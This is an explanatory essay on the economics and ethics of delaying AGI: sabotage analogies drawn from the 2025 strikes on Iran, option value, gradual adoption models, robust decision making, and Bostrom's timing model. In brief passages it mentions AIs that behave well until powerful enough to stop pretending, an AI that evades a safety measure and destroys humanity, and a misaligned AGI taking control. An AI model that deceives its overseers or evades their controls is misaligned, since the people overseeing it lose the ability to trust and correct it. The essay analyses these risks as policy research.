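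In June 2025 states used far more force. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. Official assessments soon diverged:

- A preliminary report by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the setback at a few months.
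- The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.
- The Pentagon's spokesman gave an estimate of one to two years.
- Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

These estimates partly measure different things, since a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it has rebuilt a plant. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium when the war began, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November 2025 its inspectors still couldn't verify where the material was. American intelligence had judged in March 2025 that Iran wasn't building a weapon, so it is hard to say that the strikes prevented one. The strikes destroyed equipment, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about what remained.

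In some ways, AI projects look easier to delay than these programmes. A uranium stockpile keeps its value for decades, while an AI model soon falls behind its competitors. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in early 2025, so a six-month delay could erase the American lead. The supply of advanced chips also depends on very few manufacturers.

Other differences make AI projects harder to set back and riskier to attack. A copy of a model fits on a few storage devices, and its developer can restore it in another building as soon as it has the chips. A data centre that trains a dangerous AI may also serve hospitals and banks, so attacking it could do more collateral damage. Most importantly, China and the United States could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which neither Iraq nor Iran had. Even if bombing Iran delayed its nuclear programme by two years,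 that is little evidence that China or the United States could delay the other's AI projects and survive.

### What a winner would still face

States would have less reason to sabotage each other if winning the race were worth less than they think. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it is. It describes five catastrophic risks, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

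- A misaligned AGI takes control.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to seize power.
- A country that is losing the race starts a preventive war.
- Rapid changes damage one social system after another until society can't recover.
- People hand over decisions to obedient AIs, a little at a time, until humans no longer control their own institutions.

Solving alignment removes only the first of these five risks. Someone could reject one of them and still have to worry about the others. If each had a 5% chance of happening and they were statistically independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. A country that won the race with a perfectly aligned AGI would still face a chance of about 19%. The real risks may be linked, and a winner that dominated the world would have little to fear from a preventive war. But it would have to survive until it won, and the other three risks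 would remain.

*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether the winner would dominate its rivals. An AI may need to be many steps ahead of rival AIs to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and a state that is falling behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its work. If an intelligence explosion did produce such a gap, it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI.

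A simple game shows how much these arguments change. Without them, a country gets 4 points if it alone races, 3 if nobody does, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so it should race whatever the rival does. The dangers of a race reduce the score when both race from 2 to 1, and doubts about dominance reduce the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. Racing is then no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it still gives 1 point instead of 0 if the rival races, so a country that can't influence its rival should still race.

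The argument therefore depends on whether a country can influence its rival's decision to race. *Against racing to AGI* warns that only the order of the payoffs matters, but if we take the numbers literally, a country that races can expect 1.2 points when there is a 90% chance that its rival will race too. Holding back is better if doing so lowers the rival's chance of racing below 60%. A threat of sabotage might lower it that far, but it might also start the war that both countries wanted to avoid. For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* regards deterrence as uncertain and puts more hope in cooperation.

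## Why delay can be the safer aim when little is known

Burning chips, copying researchers and sabotaging a rival would at best buy time, and somebody would still have to solve the remaining problem before that time ran out. If these plans only buy time, it may be better to aim for delay openly and look for milder ways to achieve it. No single author makes the whole case for this, which comes partly from writers on AI safety and partly from economists writing about forests and motorways.

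### What each aim has to get right

A plan to remove the danger permanently has to work the first time because, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, people could not undo a loss of control over AIs more powerful than themselves. The plan also has to be based on a correct understanding of the danger. A group that fears only misaligned AI might solve that problem completely and still leave a dictator in charge of an obedient AI. Finally, the solution has to last, which is why Yudkowsky didn't count destroying the world's chip factories once as a pivotal act. If a plan has an 80% chance of meeting each of these three conditions, and the chances are independent, it has about a 51% chance of meeting them all.

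Delay is less demanding than permanent prevention, because a measure that stops half of the dangerous projects still does some good. People can renew it when it expires, or change it if they find it restricts the wrong thing.

A simple formula shows how much partial success is worth. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If it stays constant, the chance of surviving *T* years is

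(1 − *h*)^*T*

If the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year, humanity has a 35% chance of surviving ten years. Cutting the risk to 5% raises that chance to 60%, and halving the risk again raises it to 78%. Neither cut removes the danger, and the measures behind them could be quite different from each other.

### The value of keeping options open

The argument that people should prefer choices they can correct comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered developments that would permanently destroy a natural area whose value nobody yet knew. They concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict such development somewhat. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), discussed a motorway around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain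 quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Planners who wait can still build the road later, but once they cut down an old forest, they can't restore it if it turns out to be valuable. Option value is the extra value a choice has because it leaves other choices open until more is known.

For example, suppose experts disagree about two models of AI risk, A and B, and A has a 60% chance of being true. An irreversible act is worth 1 if A is true and 0 if B is true. A safer alternative is worth 0.5 either way. People can also wait before choosing, but waiting carries a 5% chance of losing everything. Their options are then worth:

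- Acting now: 0.60
- Waiting and learning which model is true: 0.95 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.76
- Waiting without learning anything: 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57

The best option is to find out more and then choose. A planner who compares only the averages, 0.60 for the act and 0.50 for the alternative, misses this option and acts now. Delay is better than acting now only if people learn something from it.

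Waiting can be worthwhile even if they aren't sure to discover the true model. If they have a chance *k* of discovering it, waiting is worth 0.57 + 0.19*k*, which exceeds 0.60 once *k* is above about 16%. However, the evidence has to be good enough to change their minds. Suppose they wait for a study that picks the right model 60% of the time. If it favours B, the chance that A is true only falls to 50%, so the act still looks as good as the alternative and they have no reason to switch. The study would have to be right more than about 66% of the time to justify the 5% risk of waiting.

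The case for waiting also weakens as people become more certain. In this example, someone who gives A more than about a 90% chance should act immediately, even if waiting were certain to reveal the truth. Christiano objected that preferring a laboratory's takeover to ordinary politics takes extreme confidence about policy. If he's right that nobody should have such confidence, waiting to learn more looks better, provided it isn't too dangerous. If the risk from waiting is more than 25%, acting now would be better even if waiting guaranteed an answer.

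Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered all-or-nothing choices, but economists have found that the advice to hold back can fail when people choose how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the advice holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for larger ones later.

Option value does not favour every kind of delay. Building an AI to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced chips would count as an irreversible act, while a treaty that governments can amend is closer to waiting.

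### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology that can spread through an economy a little at a time. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may bring a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some sectors can't switch back. Where the damage would exceed what the new technology produces, a planner should let a sector switch only if

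today's gain > (chance of disaster now) × (chance of getting stuck) × (loss from getting stuck)

The planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming and adds more dangerous sectors. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster lies ahead starts at 20%, and such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

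In this example, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and each sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck. The planner should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

It can make sense to adopt a better technology more slowly, but only if the potential damage is large. A more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. If a disaster would do little damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

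Private companies will usually move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology according to the danger in each sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning depends on how people learn about the danger. For simplicity, they assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, but they acknowledge that early use might teach people more. If people can discover a harm only by using the technology, a complete halt means waiting without learning, which in the earlier example was worth less than acting now. Gans (2024) examines how learning relates to the pace of adoption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*.

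Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise. A regulator would either release a system immediately or test it in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Testing would let people learn about the system before committing to its release, as long as it couldn't do irreversible harm during the test.

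Years without a disaster may also be much less reassuring with AI than they are in the model. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, warn that a dangerous AI may behave well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Twenty quiet years would then show mainly that no AI had become that powerful. The model also assumes that an economy survives the disaster and that some sectors can switch back, and neither would be true of extinction. So its 40 and 60 years aren't recommendations for AGI, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves advise caution in interpreting their conclusions.

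### When nobody agrees on the odds

These calculations all require probabilities, and experts may have no good way to agree on them. Doctors can estimate how often a disease occurs by counting cases. *Global Environmental Risks*, a paper on the economics of climate change, points out that nobody can do this for a change in the global climate, because it is a unique event. The arrival of superintelligence is also a unique event, so nobody can estimate its probabilities by counting cases either.

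Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, try to make the problem easier by describing four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals may not lead it to destroy us, or we may be able to detect and disable any system whose goals would. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ways have failed. If each way has a 50% chance of working, the chance of doom is about 6%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%.

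Fairly ordinary disagreements about the parts therefore produce very large disagreements about the total. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, Grossi (2025) distinguishes risk from uncertainty and argues that someone who knows nothing about the layers should estimate a higher chance of doom than one might first expect, because of how the layers are related.

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for such cases, called robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and Bankes described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It begins with possible policies instead of a forecast:

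1. Analysts list several policies and a wide range of futures, including ones based on rival models.
2. They calculate how each policy would perform in each future, and how far it would fall short of the best policy for that future.
3. They look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails badly.
4. They revise the policy, often by adding a warning sign that would trigger a change of course, and test it again.

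Only then do the people making the decision need to consider how likely the bad conditions are. The earlier example shows how this can help:

| Policy | Value if A is true | Value if B is true | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Take the safer alternative now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |

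Waiting and learning comes within 0.05 of the best policy under both models, though it isn't the best under either. People who disagreed completely about A and B could therefore still agree to wait if they expected to learn. If they learned nothing and then acted, they could lose as much as if they had acted immediately.

The method doesn't determine which futures to include, so analysts have to judge which ones are plausible enough to matter. If they add one in which a careless rival destroys the world during the wait, waiting is worth nothing in that future, and the table supports waiting less clearly.

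### A delay needs an exit

If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays constant, the chance of survival approaches zero over time, however small the risk is. At 5% a year, the chance of surviving 50 years is 8%, and the chance of surviving a century is 0.6%. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%. *AI Survival Stories* uses this kind of reasoning to argue against relying permanently on human oversight of powerful AI. Overseers and shutdown switches each have some chance of failing, and small risks build up over thousands of years.

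The hazard rate therefore has to fall towards zero fast enough. If it starts at 5% and drops by a tenth of its value each year, humanity has about a 60% chance of surviving the danger forever. If the rate is instead one in 11 in the first year, one in 12 in the second, and so on, it still falls towards zero, but too slowly. The chance of survival is then 50% after ten years and 10% after ninety, and it continues to fall towards zero.

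A delay needs an exit condition, something that must be true before the delay can end safely. For example, researchers might have to show that an alignment method works on systems much more capable than the ones they developed it on. Arnold similarly complained that people were calling delays pivotal without saying how anyone would use the time.

Suppose a group could attempt a permanent solution today with a 40% chance of success, and failure would kill everyone. If it waits ten years with a 5% risk of catastrophe each year, it has only a 60% chance of getting to try. The wait is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success above 67%. If the risk is 10% each year, the wait can't be worthwhile even if it guarantees success, because the chance of surviving the ten years is only 35%.

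The group can also decide year by year whether to keep waiting. Leaving aside deaths from other causes, another year helps if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1/(1 − *h*), where *h* is the hazard rate for that year. At a hazard rate of 5%, a group with a 40% chance of success should wait if the year will raise that chance above 42.1%. A group already at 90% would need to exceed 94.7%, which may be much harder. At some point research will probably slow down so much that another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes, even though the solution is still imperfect.

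Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting such conditions in advance for a hypothetical American government project to build AGI. The project would keep assessing how hard alignment was, for instance by checking whether methods for reducing deception kept working as models grew. It would define levels of risk at which development must stop, and require a positive case for safety before each new stage. She also wants its leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race if they find they can't build AGI safely.

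A delay can also hold back the research needed to end it safely. Sterri and Skjelbred consider a ban that labour movements win because AI is taking people's jobs. They worry that the ban might stall alignment research, since voters could come to distrust or prohibit anything that might lead to advanced AI. In the best case, the movements would distinguish alignment research from capabilities research, and alignment would improve until it was safe to lift the ban.

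They also describe a ban on using AI that still allows research on it. Investors could keep funding more powerful systems in the hope of getting the ban lifted, and companies would release these systems all at once when it ended. Suppose the ban looked very successful for ten years because it reduced the hazard rate to 2% a year, but its end brought a 40% chance of catastrophe in the eleventh year. Humanity would have a 49% chance of surviving all eleven years, compared with 57% at a steady 5% a year.

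### The climber and the chalk

Some delays could be harmful because they postpone a failure until AI is more dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare this to helping a rock climber who is bound to fall. She is only a little over a metre up when she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't save her, but it may get her high enough for the fall to kill her, so the bystander should refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form:

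1. Sooner or later, AI will cause a serious disaster. (They suggest counting only events that directly kill at least 10,000 people.)
2. The first disaster can be expected to do more harm if AI has become more capable by then.
3. Safety measures postpone that disaster until AI is more capable.
4. People shouldn't take steps that they expect to make the world worse.
5. So people shouldn't adopt these safety measures.

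The argument applies to AI because making AI safer may encourage people to build more powerful AI. It doesn't apply to safety in general, since checking aircraft, for example, doesn't make them steadily more dangerous.

Cappelen and colleagues argue against the optimistic hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows and so prevent the disaster altogether. They say that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires very precise control, which a powerful system does not need in order to do enormous damage. Even if AI increased safety and danger equally on average, danger would sometimes be ahead, and those periods would do more harm the later they came.

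Others would focus on limiting the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that damage limitation relies on the same fallible people and equipment, and that it may change when disasters happen. If it makes some come earlier and others later, the extra harm from the late ones may outweigh the benefit of the early ones. They accept that some measures could both prevent a fall and soften it, like handles fixed to the rock that the climber can also grab as she falls.

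The remaining replies depend on more than the first disaster. People might learn more from a bigger failure, AI might do enough good beforehand to outweigh the harm, or later disasters might happen whatever anyone does. To illustrate the last possibility, the philosophers imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you obviously should, even though the first attack will then be larger. They accept this but doubt that AI disasters are independent in this way, because preventing an early one might make AI look safe, attract more investment and bring the final one closer.

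The village example is the most damaging to their argument because it shows that the argument works only if an early disaster makes later ones less likely or less severe. A climber who breaks her ankle stops climbing, but if AI companies carried on after a disaster that killed 10,000 people, letting it happen would have achieved nothing.

Suppose preventing an early disaster would leave a later one certain, and the later one would kill ten times as many people. Then prevention reduces expected deaths unless the early disaster had more than a 10% chance of averting the later one. If the early disaster would kill 10,000 people and the later one all eight billion of us, that threshold drops to one in 800,000. This makes the argument against preventing the early disaster hard to dismiss for anyone who counts only expected deaths. But these thresholds hold only if the work of preventing the early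 disaster does nothing to prevent the later one. If that work teaches people something useful about controlling AI, even a small effect could outweigh the chance that the early disaster would scare people into averting the later one.

Cappelen and colleagues note that if there is a maximum amount of damage, the argument stops working once a failure could cause it. This limit matters for pivotal acts because someone who expects the first AGI failure to kill everyone gains nothing from having that failure sooner, unless some outcomes are worse than extinction.

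Safety work that allows development to continue is like chalk that helps a climber get higher, but a halt to capability research keeps her where she is. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Their argument counts much more against measures that make more powerful AI acceptable than against measures that stop people from building it.

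### Using accidents to get a ban

*AI Survival Stories* uses this to criticize accident prevention as a survival strategy. In its example, a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody bans further research, because nothing terrible has happened, and in 2040 a stronger AI evades the measure and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have stopped the research in time. The paper suggests using accidents and near-accidents to build support for a ban, which it calls "accident leveraging". It doesn't conclude that people should never prevent accidents, since prevention saves lives directly and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

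Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never happen or might not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, and a very large one might come too late. There might also be no warning if dangerous AIs behave well until they can take over.

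They would rather use public anger over lost jobs, which they suggest could mean supporting faster automation in the short run. They admit that mass unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power or make war more likely. Those are serious harms to risk for a political reaction that nobody can control, and risking them seems to raise much the same ethical problem.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they want people to make use of accidents, not to cause them or, in any morally important sense, allow them. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. It has mostly produced temporary delays, though New Jersey still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol. They also point out that the more widely an economy uses AI, the harder AI becomes to remove. Temporary delays would disappoint anyone who wants to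 stop AI forever, but they could be very useful to alignment researchers who need another ten years.

Both papers depend on an event shocking enough to change politics. Vredenburgh, another commentator, points to risks that build up gradually. As Cappelen and his co-authors understand her point, avoiding any step likely to cause grave harm works less well against such risks, because no single step seems dangerous enough to rule out. A government waiting for an obvious moment to begin a delay might never find one. It could still draft the necessary laws in advance, ready to use after an accident, without neglecting any safety measure.

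### Delays that nobody can undo

A long delay will probably need inspectors, controls on chips and some way to punish violators. These institutions could outlast the reason for creating them. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that a ban could come about because powerful people realise that AI threatens the arrangements that benefit them. These people would have little reason to admit that the condition for ending the ban had been met, and their control over computing might help them stay in power. A ban that permanently deprived humanity of most of its potential would itself be an existential catastrophe.

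To add this risk to the earlier example, suppose that a permanent delay is worth 0.2 and that people will learn which model is true if the delay ends. Waiting is still better than acting now if the chance of a permanent delay is below about 28%. Someone who expects a worldwide system of AI controls to become permanent may therefore reasonably oppose it, even if they accept Arrow, Fisher and Henry's arguments about keeping options open.

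Governments could reduce this risk by making the controls expire unless they vote to renew them. But a ban that is easy to end is more likely to end while it is still needed, and a ban that requires unanimous agreement to repeal could last long after it has stopped being useful. Its designers will have to choose between these dangers before they know how long alignment will take.

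## What delay costs: Bostrom's timing model

Delaying superintelligence can lead to more deaths even if no catastrophe happens during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could save most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a delay can be justified despite these deaths.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill him fairly soon. If surgeons are improving, he may do better to wait, though he could die while waiting.

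Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, human extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive, not because it prevents future generations from existing. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation. He says this perspective might be part of a more complicated view, but doesn't claim that it is the right one overall.

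In his simplest version, people launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *P* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *P* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would drop to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

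### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when safety research has made success more likely. Bostrom's basic timing model has four inputs:

- *p*₀, the chance that launching today would kill everyone
- *r*, the rate at which safety work reduces that chance
- *m*₀, the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40
- *m*₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400

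The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is zero or negative, they should launch immediately. Bostrom then adds a discount rate, for people who care less about years further in the future, and a higher quality of life after launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many combinations, including these:

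| Risk today | Yearly cut in risk | Best wait | With 3% discounting | With 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |

A very high starting risk doesn't necessarily call for a long delay, because the risk level at which people should launch doesn't depend on the starting risk. In the basic model, they should launch once the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). That is about 19% if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, and 3% if it removes half. Starting at 99% instead of 50% lengthens the wait by about six and a half years in the first case and one year in the second. If safety work achieves nothing, people should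 launch either now or never. Waits are longest when the risk is very high and research is slow but still useful.

This result relies on the assumption that research removes the same fraction of the risk every year. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, the first cut, from 99% to 89%, may take much longer than later ones.

The table also shows that when research is slow, the best wait depends heavily on how much people value later years and a better life. At 50% risk and 1% progress, it goes from nothing to 29 years and back to nothing as Bostrom changes those assumptions. With fast progress, the same changes hardly matter. Someone who expects alignment to take decades therefore gets much less guidance from the model than someone who expects it to take a few years.

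In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes that extra years are worth less the longer a life already is, which makes people more cautious. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 12.5 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 21%.

The optimal wait also differs from person to person. With a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, the basic formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one.

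### When a pause should come

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI and before they release it widely, because they could then study the actual system in confinement and use it to help with the research. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

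In one example, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. The best pause in the model after building AGI is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 4.5 years if it is 95%. The first two figures recur in Bostrom's results because his two fastest periods of research end at those times, which he chose himself. The model gives a good reason to pause while research is going quickly, but no evidence about how long the fast research will last.

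Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. The first half is more controversial. In another example, AGI is 20 years away, the risk of launching today is 50%, and safety work cuts it by 5% a year. If people could get AGI immediately, Bostrom's advice is to do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. By his figures, the launch would have about a 26% chance of killing everyone. Waiting the 20 years and then taking the best pause would lower that to about 10%. He accepts the extra risk because most people now alive would otherwise have to wait two more decades, and many would die first.

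In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits this result much better than it fits the several-year waits elsewhere in the paper.

The advice to hurry and then pause also requires a developer with enough of a lead to stop. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. The leader might manage a 3.6-month pause alone, but a 1.3-year pause would probably need its rivals' agreement. If hurrying has made those rivals more desperate, as Critch would expect, they may be less willing to agree.

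Bostrom adds safety tests to the model and lets developers decide how long to pause as the results come in, instead of choosing the length in advance. This preserves some of the option value of waiting. In one case, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because developers can stop waiting once a system has passed enough tests, but the average risk rises slightly.

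Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A pause might also push AI work into military projects or less careful countries. He shares the worries that AI could leap ahead when a pause ended and that a temporary pause could become permanent. He therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on safety work, since that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

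### A break-even rule

The earlier rule for deciding year by year, that another year of waiting must multiply the chance of success by more than 1/(1 − *h*), also shows how much a year of research has to achieve. Let *P* be the chance that building superintelligence now ends in disaster, *m* the chance of dying from something else during the next year, and *d* the amount by which a year of research would lower *P*. With *m* in place of the hazard rate *h*, waiting is better if *d* is greater than *m*(1 − *P*)/(1 − *m*). Since *m* is small, this is very nearly

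*d* > *m*(1 − *P*)

The factor 1 − *P* is there because someone who dies while waiting would have gained from an immediate launch only if it had succeeded.

About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If *P* is 30%, another year of delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers *P* by more than about 0.5 percentage points. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would instead count the chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered plague, destroys humanity during that year. Research would then have to lower *P* by 0.07 points if that chance is 0.1%, or by 0.7 points if it is 1%.

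Bostrom's basic model implies almost the same rule, but he subtracts *m*₁ from the right-hand side because the years people live while they wait also have some value. The larger difference is his death rate of 2.5% a year, which raises the threshold at *P* = 30% to about 1.7 points. He gets this rate by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left have the same chance of dying every year, but the chance is low for most people now and rises as they age. At his rate, 21% of people now alive would die during a 9.4-year wait, compared with about 7% at the present rate, or somewhat more allowing for ageing. So he overstates the loss from a short delay by a factor of about three.

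This makes a large difference to how long people should wait. If the risk starts at 30% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the rule gives:

| What counts as the cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when the risk reaches | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 4 years |
| Individual deaths, at the present rate | 0.75% | 7% | 14 years |
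| Other existential risks only | 0.1% | 1% | 33 years |

The 14 years are probably a little too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already balanced the same two dangers, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. Binder also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should. Better safety techniques could therefore increase the total danger in some cases. A developer who would never launch at a risk of 60% might launch if a new technique reduced it to 15%, even though humanity would still be better off waiting.

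The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, also recognises that delay can harm people now alive and leave humanity less secure against other dangers. He still thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would slow down considerably as it approached very powerful AI. The rule favours slowing down if safety research is making reasonable progress, since that would reduce a 30% risk by at least half a percentage point in a year. He finds it much harder to say whether real governments could restrain AI without creating other dangers.

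### Who counts

Kulveit objected to Bostrom's model in a LessWrong comment, arguing that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, for example, and they don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He accepted that the wish for the world to continue needed a separate analysis. The omission is serious even on a person-affecting view, because the people who have this wish are alive now.

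Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the analysis was unreasonable because it ignored future generations. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a very slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom answered that governments behave more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive at the time went on to have a happy life.

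Both observations seem right, and they are compatible. People can care much less about future generations than about their own families and still care enough to reject a 26% risk of extinction that they might have accepted for themselves alone.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued almost the opposite case, counting everyone who might live if humanity spread through space. On that view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Deaths during the delay hardly affect the decision, and the main reason to hurry is that something else might destroy humanity first. The two papers are consistent because they start from different assumptions about whose interests matter. If other existential risks are about 0.1% a year and people die at the present rate, a year of research that lowered a 30% risk to 29% would be worth waiting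 for on either view.

Another commenter complained that Bostrom treats death as the worst possible result, when a few people who controlled an obedient superintelligence could keep everyone else in servitude forever. Somebody replied that machines would remove the economic reason for servitude, but the commenter thought powerful people might want to dominate others anyway. If half of all failed launches led to 1,400 years of servitude, each as bad as a year after a successful launch would be good, the highest risk worth taking in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97% to 65%.

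### If the background risk changes

Bostrom agrees that a much longer delay would be reasonable if people developed effective anti-ageing medicine without superintelligence. In one of his examples, AGI is available now and has an 80% chance of killing everyone. The best pause is 6.3 years at present death rates. It would be 18 years if medicine had already cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence, or 34 if people also cared more about the distant future. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusions more than many of the details he models carefully.

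A commenter proposed cryonics as a safer gamble than superintelligence. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that doctors can later revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. He sees more hope in ordinary medicine, which limited AI might speed up, and he takes this as another reason to pause late.

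The background risk could also rise. AI just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or bring on a major war. When Bostrom assumes that the death rate doubles once AGI becomes available, the pause in his earlier example with a starting risk of 95% shrinks from 4.5 years to 1.3. Under the break-even rule, if the background risk were 3% a year, research would have to take 2.1 percentage points off a 30% risk to justify another year of delay.

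How much the background risk rises depends partly on who delays. A halt by all developers would prevent some dangers that a halt by one would not, but it might create others, such as a conflict over suspected cheating.

Faster economic growth might also lower the risk in the long run. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled a "time of perils" in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell. As Bostrom summarises the model, people in this period are advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy humanity but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As they get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, so they become more willing to pay for safety. Faster growth may make each year more dangerous but get humanity through the period sooner.

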